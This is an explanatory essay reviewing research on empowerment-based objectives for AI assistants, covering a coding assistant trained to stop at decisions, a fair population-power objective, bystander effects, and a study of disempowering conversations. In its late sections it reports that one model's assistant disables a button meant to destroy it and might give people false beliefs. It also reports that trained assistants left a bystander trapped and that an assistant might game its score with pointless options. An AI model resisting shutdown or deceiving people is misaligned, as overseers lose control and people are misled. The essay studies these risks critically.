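The reward is large when the person's action made the outcome much more likely than it would otherwise have been. For the woman who takes door B one time in ten, the reward is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for each trip through door B and 0.15 bits for each trip through door A, an average of 0.47 bits. An assistant that learns by trial and error could find that her unusual choices bring the largest rewards, though these shrink as the choices become more common.

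Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people achieve their aims on average. The proof assumes that people's aims are spread evenly over all possible states and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. A high score therefore guarantees some success, but a low score doesn't imply failure, since the woman who always takes door A scores zero and may still get exactly what she wants every time.

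In simulated games of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the method scored higher in all three kitchens than a random assistant, AvE and a method that inferred the partner's reward. In one kitchen, the Cramped Room, it scored 91, compared with 69 for the random assistant, 39 for reward inference and 5 for AvE. The researchers tested the assistant only with a program trained to imitate people, not with real people. A program with fixed responses can't acquire a habit, so these results don't show whether the assistant would change people's habits.

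The researchers also warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of vacation, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having children for that reason.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Coding assistants often write a long block that contains a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted their assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

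For training, they took finished programs, cut each at a random point, and chose the longest continuation that a language model found predictable enough:

$$i^{*} = \max\{\, i : -\log \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

Tokens are the short pieces of text a language model processes, π̂ is the model's probability for the continuation, and η is the threshold. In the hallway, this assistant would walk the woman to the doors and leave her there.

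The connection to effective empowerment is loose. The entropy of a programmer's next token is an upper limit on how much that token can influence the rest of the program, and the researchers roughly estimate this entropy from how unlikely the token is under the language model. But a token can be hard to predict and still hardly matter, such as a variable name that could be either "total" or "result".

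They tested the method on programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 percent higher than with a more conventionally fine-tuned assistant. The same language model had written the training programs, but the method also did better when a different model played the programmer.

A double-blind study with 18 people compared the assistant with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens.

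| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78 percent is 14 people out of 18 (p = 0.015). Only 61 percent found its suggestions more relevant, which was not statistically significant. The rates imply that each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and about 21 of the untrained assistant's, so people seem to have preferred an assistant that wrote less of their code. That fits the researchers' aim, but people could also have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less.

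The threshold also differed between the tests. By the researchers' formula, the assistant for the simulated programmer trained on continuations with a probability above 80 percent, while the version that people used trained on anything above about 6 percent, which is a loose standard for calling a continuation obvious.

This assistant learned from a fixed set of finished programs and got no reward for what its users did next, so it had no incentive to change anyone's habits, even though its objective comes from effective empowerment. Whether a system learns from people it has already influenced can matter as much as the formula for its objective.

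### Counting goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that capacity has no clear connection to goals. They begin with a set of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, they calculate C, the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power I and the total for a population P are

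$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where h is a person. The exponent ζ is above 1, which favors goals she can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The parameter ξ protects people with little power.

Their objective relies on a model of how she would behave if she had each goal, including her mistakes and what she doesn't know, and uses neither capacity nor her actual choices. The table gives all three quantities for the hallway, with ζ = 2 and no discount, assuming the only possible goals are being in each of the rooms.

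| Situation | Capacity | Mutual information under actual behavior | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows both doors and always takes A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She knows both doors and takes each half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She always takes A because she doesn't know about B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She always takes A, and B leads to room A half the time | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| She always takes A, and there is a third door she knows about | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

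The third row is the best argument for individual power. Telling her about door B gives her a choice she didn't effectively have, and only individual power rewards an assistant for telling her even if she never uses the door. People who had heard only trance were in a similar position with quiet electronic music.

Individual power also limits how many options an assistant should show. If a person picks from a menu of k items and sometimes errs, each extra item adds a goal but makes every goal harder to hit. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number is

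$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where β is larger for people who choose more accurately. With β at 2, two options give 0.63 bits of power, six give 1.09 and twenty give 0.65. An assistant that maximized capacity would offer as many as possible. This is a tidy account of choice overload, but it treats anything missing from the menu as unattainable.

The population formula addresses the problem that an assistant serving one person can disempower others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximize one simulated user's effective empowerment on small grids that also contained a bystander. Compared with a randomly acting assistant, the trained ones reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a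 corner because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49 to 96 percent of layouts. These rates count any loss of empowerment, however small.

With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total P of 0. If an assistant takes away one person's only choice to raise the other to 2 bits, P falls to −0.32, and no further gain for the other person can make up the loss. Heitzig and Potham then combine P over time and over uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to the worst cases. Their assistant would favor actions that score well without always taking the best one, in case the score is incomplete.

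So far the evidence for this design consists of informal predictions and proofs about very simple situations. Some of the predicted behavior is appealing, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible step, but some is unappealing. In most versions of one model, the assistant disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. Heitzig and Potham also say that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would lead them to cooperate less well.

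### What each objective rewards

The table compares these proposals with Google's multiplied reward for discovering new interests.

| | Discovery reward | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Fair objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unfamiliar topics that people consume | Outcomes a person could cause | Outcomes that vary with what the person does | Goals a person could attain by trying |
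| Is enjoyment required? | Yes, as measured by response | No | No | No |
| Who defines the categories? | Engineers, from patterns of viewing | Designers, through the list of actions and states | A learned model of states | Designers, through the set of possible goals |
| How does the system observe success? | Behavior after each recommendation | Simulated actions | Actual actions and what follows | Predictions from models of people and the world |
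| What can it change to score higher? | What people see and watch | People's surroundings | Surroundings and habits | Surroundings, knowledge and beliefs |

Not requiring people to enjoy their options keeps an assistant from mistaking compulsive use for benefit. But unlike Google's recommender, an assistant that maximizes capacity can then receive a high reward for options that nobody wants.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an assistant could set up the same environment. In one, a person can attain any of four goals. In the other, the person can't attain any of them but can flip seven switches that have no effect on the goals. Over three steps, the setup with the switches has the higher capacity, at 9 bits compared with 3.70 for the one with attainable goals.

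The recommender's category problem recurs here, because the switches score as empowering only because the designer counted every position as a different state. They add nothing to individual power only because someone left them off the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an assistant could exploit the choice of that list, and they don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

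### Inferring benefit from influenced behavior

Evidence from recommender systems applies best when a system infers benefit from behavior it has influenced. Google's discovery reward couldn't distinguish a new interest in woodworking from an old one. Effective empowerment has the same problem with door B. A woman who starts using the door may have gained an option, learned of one she already had, or given in to an assistant that kept suggesting it, and her movements could be the same in all three cases.

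Training on such a signal can distort a recommender's output. When Google rewarded a language model for topics that users were predicted to like, the model soon repeated a few popular words. An assistant scored on varied behavior might learn to offer pointless alternatives, since choosing among them at random produces high mutual information.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's view of reality, lead to value judgments that aren't the user's own, or prompt actions against the user's values. Conversations with more of this potential got higher approval ratings from users. The correlation doesn't show that people like being disempowered, since people who ask for help with a painful personal matter may be more grateful for any answer. But it is a good reason not to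 use approval as the test of whether an assistant has widened someone's options.

The argument is weaker against capacity, which an assistant can calculate from what a person is physically able to do. The fair objective falls in between. It doesn't reward varied behavior, but it needs a model of how people pursue goals. If that model is built from data on people who already rely on assistants, it will include their dependence. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that using predictions to make decisions can change what is being predicted.

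### Cheap videos and new abilities

One reason to doubt that findings from recommender systems apply to assistants is that a bad recommendation does little harm. Someone who dislikes a documentary stops watching it, and her other options are unchanged. Google's exploration experiments could therefore show people many unknown videos to find a few good ones. An assistant that experimented this freely with a person's job applications or savings could do damage that no later success would repair. People's tolerance for exploration in a video feed is very weak evidence about whether they would tolerate it in such decisions.

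Recommender results may also understate the possible benefits. Most items a recommender leaves out are still in the catalog, so showing one makes it easier to find but rarely gives the user a new option. AI answers to news readers go a little further because they contain new text, but they draw on articles readers could already have opened. An assistant that clears a blocked path or gets a program working can create an option that didn't exist. The tiny gains from diversifying YouTube's homepage therefore don't set an upper limit on the value of creating new options.

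The largest difference between an assistant and a recommender is that an assistant can teach. It might help someone learn to play piano music, beyond introducing her to it as a recommender can. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support human agency, includes requests to guide a student toward an answer without giving it away, and connects learning with empowerment. On this view, the recommender experiments measured something much narrower than the purpose of these assistants.

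That is persuasive about what assistants could do, but existing experiments haven't shown it. The copilot helped people land while it was running, and the coding assistant suggested text while people typed. If people lose an option when the assistant is removed, they had access to it but didn't gain an ability. Ellis and colleagues had participants work alone for 25 minutes before using either assistant but not afterward, so the study can't show whether anyone became a better programmer.

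Capacity doesn't separate the two, because it includes whatever a person can do with the assistant present. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it might at any moment start acting at random or even trying to reduce people's power. It would then score higher by leaving people with skills and tools that work without it.
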